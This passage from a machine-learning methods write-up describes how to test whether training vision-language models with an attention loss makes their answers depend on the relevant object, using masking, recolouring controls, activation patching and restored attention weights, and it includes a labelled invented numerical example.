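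A model can appear more grounded in this test simply because it has become more confident. In the invented example below, training raises the effect of hiding the kite from 1.2 to 2.2, after subtracting the effect of hiding another area. But the logit difference on the original photograph grows by the same proportion, so the kite accounts for 40% of it both before and after training.

| Logit difference | Without the attention loss | With the attention loss |
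|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Fall when we hide the kite | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Fall when we hide an equal area elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fall specific to the kite | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Share of the original difference | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Reich and Schultz ran a related test on UpDn models trained with attention supervision. Their measure counts an answer as well grounded if it stays the same when the model receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only the other objects. On GQA, with corrected features, attention supervision improved both this measure and accuracy. On the photograph dataset with less precise annotations, the measure improved strongly but accuracy didn't improve consistently. The GQA result is some of the most direct evidence that an attention loss can make answers depend more on the relevant objects, although it comes from an old model with a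 single attention layer.

The hiding test is less informative if the training included hidden regions. In VisFIS, Ying and colleagues trained UpDn to answer with random objects hidden, which raised its accuracy when given only the relevant objects from 48.8% to 73.6%. Using human masks to choose which objects to hide raised it only slightly further, to 76.9%, so most of the gain came from learning to cope with missing objects. They also found that such measures predicted accuracy on questions with shifted answers no better than ordinary accuracy did.

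Replacing the object is a stronger test because the edited photograph has a specific right answer. We recolour the kite from red to blue, ask the same question and count the pairs of photographs for which the model gets both colours right. A model that always answers "red" gets half of the photographs right but none of the pairs. As a control, we recolour something else, such as a beach towel, and check that the answer stays the same. *Making the V in VQA Matter* also pairs images that have different answers to the same question, but its paired images differ in many other ways.

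For questions about location, we can move the object instead, as in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. Gerigk and colleagues use mismatched cues to change the background, which shouldn't change the model's answer. These tests should also include the models trained without the loss and with shuffled masks. If their answers match the kite's new colour as often as those of the model trained with the true masks, the true masks haven't made the answers more dependent on the kite.

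### Interventions inside the trained model

We can also repeat the activation patching after training. If a supervised head now contributes more to the answer, restoring its output from the red-kite photograph should recover more of the logit difference than before. We should compare the result with the model trained without the attention loss, using the same pairs of photographs and keeping only those that both models answer correctly. Dividing the recovered difference by the total effect helps us avoid mistaking a general rise in confidence for a larger contribution from the head.

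A second full sweep is also useful because the important heads may have changed. If the supervised heads now attend to the kite but other heads carry the information about its colour, the loss has improved the attention maps of heads the model no longer uses.

A larger patching effect still wouldn't show that the new attention is responsible. Patching copies the head's whole output, and the main loss may have taught the head to copy more colour information from the places it already attended to. To separate the two, we put the old attention back:

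1. Run the model trained without the attention loss on a photograph and question, and save the attention weights of the supervised heads.
2. Run the model trained with the loss on the same input, and replace those heads' weights with the saved ones after the softmax. Leave its values and everything else as they are.
3. Compare its accuracy with and without the replacement.

If the model writes out its reasoning, both runs need to process the same text, or the saved weights won't correspond to the right words. The replacement takes away exactly

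$$\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,u'_j$$

from each supervised head, before any effects that an earlier replacement has on later layers. In this formula, $a'_j$ and $u'_j$ belong to the model trained with the attention loss, and $a_j$ is the attention of the model trained without it.

In the example with 1,000 questions, if restoring the old attention lowers accuracy from 75.0% to about 72%, the gain depends on the redirected attention. If accuracy stays near 75%, the gain may have come from something else, such as the information the heads copy, changes in other parts of the network, or regularisation. Other heads may also be compensating for the replacement, which we can check by restoring the old attention in more heads at once.

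A fall in accuracy also needs a control, because the later layers have adapted to the new attention and may perform worse on any unfamiliar input. We should therefore restore the old attention of random heads in the same layers, which should lower accuracy much less. We can also restore the old attention in the model trained with shuffled masks. If that removes the model's gain too, the answers depend on the change in attention, but not on attention moving to the object.

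Inserting the redirected attention into the model trained without the loss tests whether that attention is sufficient on its own. A null result, like the one Zhang, Martin and colleagues got with frozen models, would be hard to interpret, because that model never learned to use the information the redirected heads would copy.

Restoring the old attention takes about two forward passes per question, or 2,000 for the whole test, which is far less compute than another training run. Evaluations of attention supervision usually report accuracy and attention maps. Anyone who has trained a model with and without the loss already has what they need to check whether accuracy depends on where the model attends.
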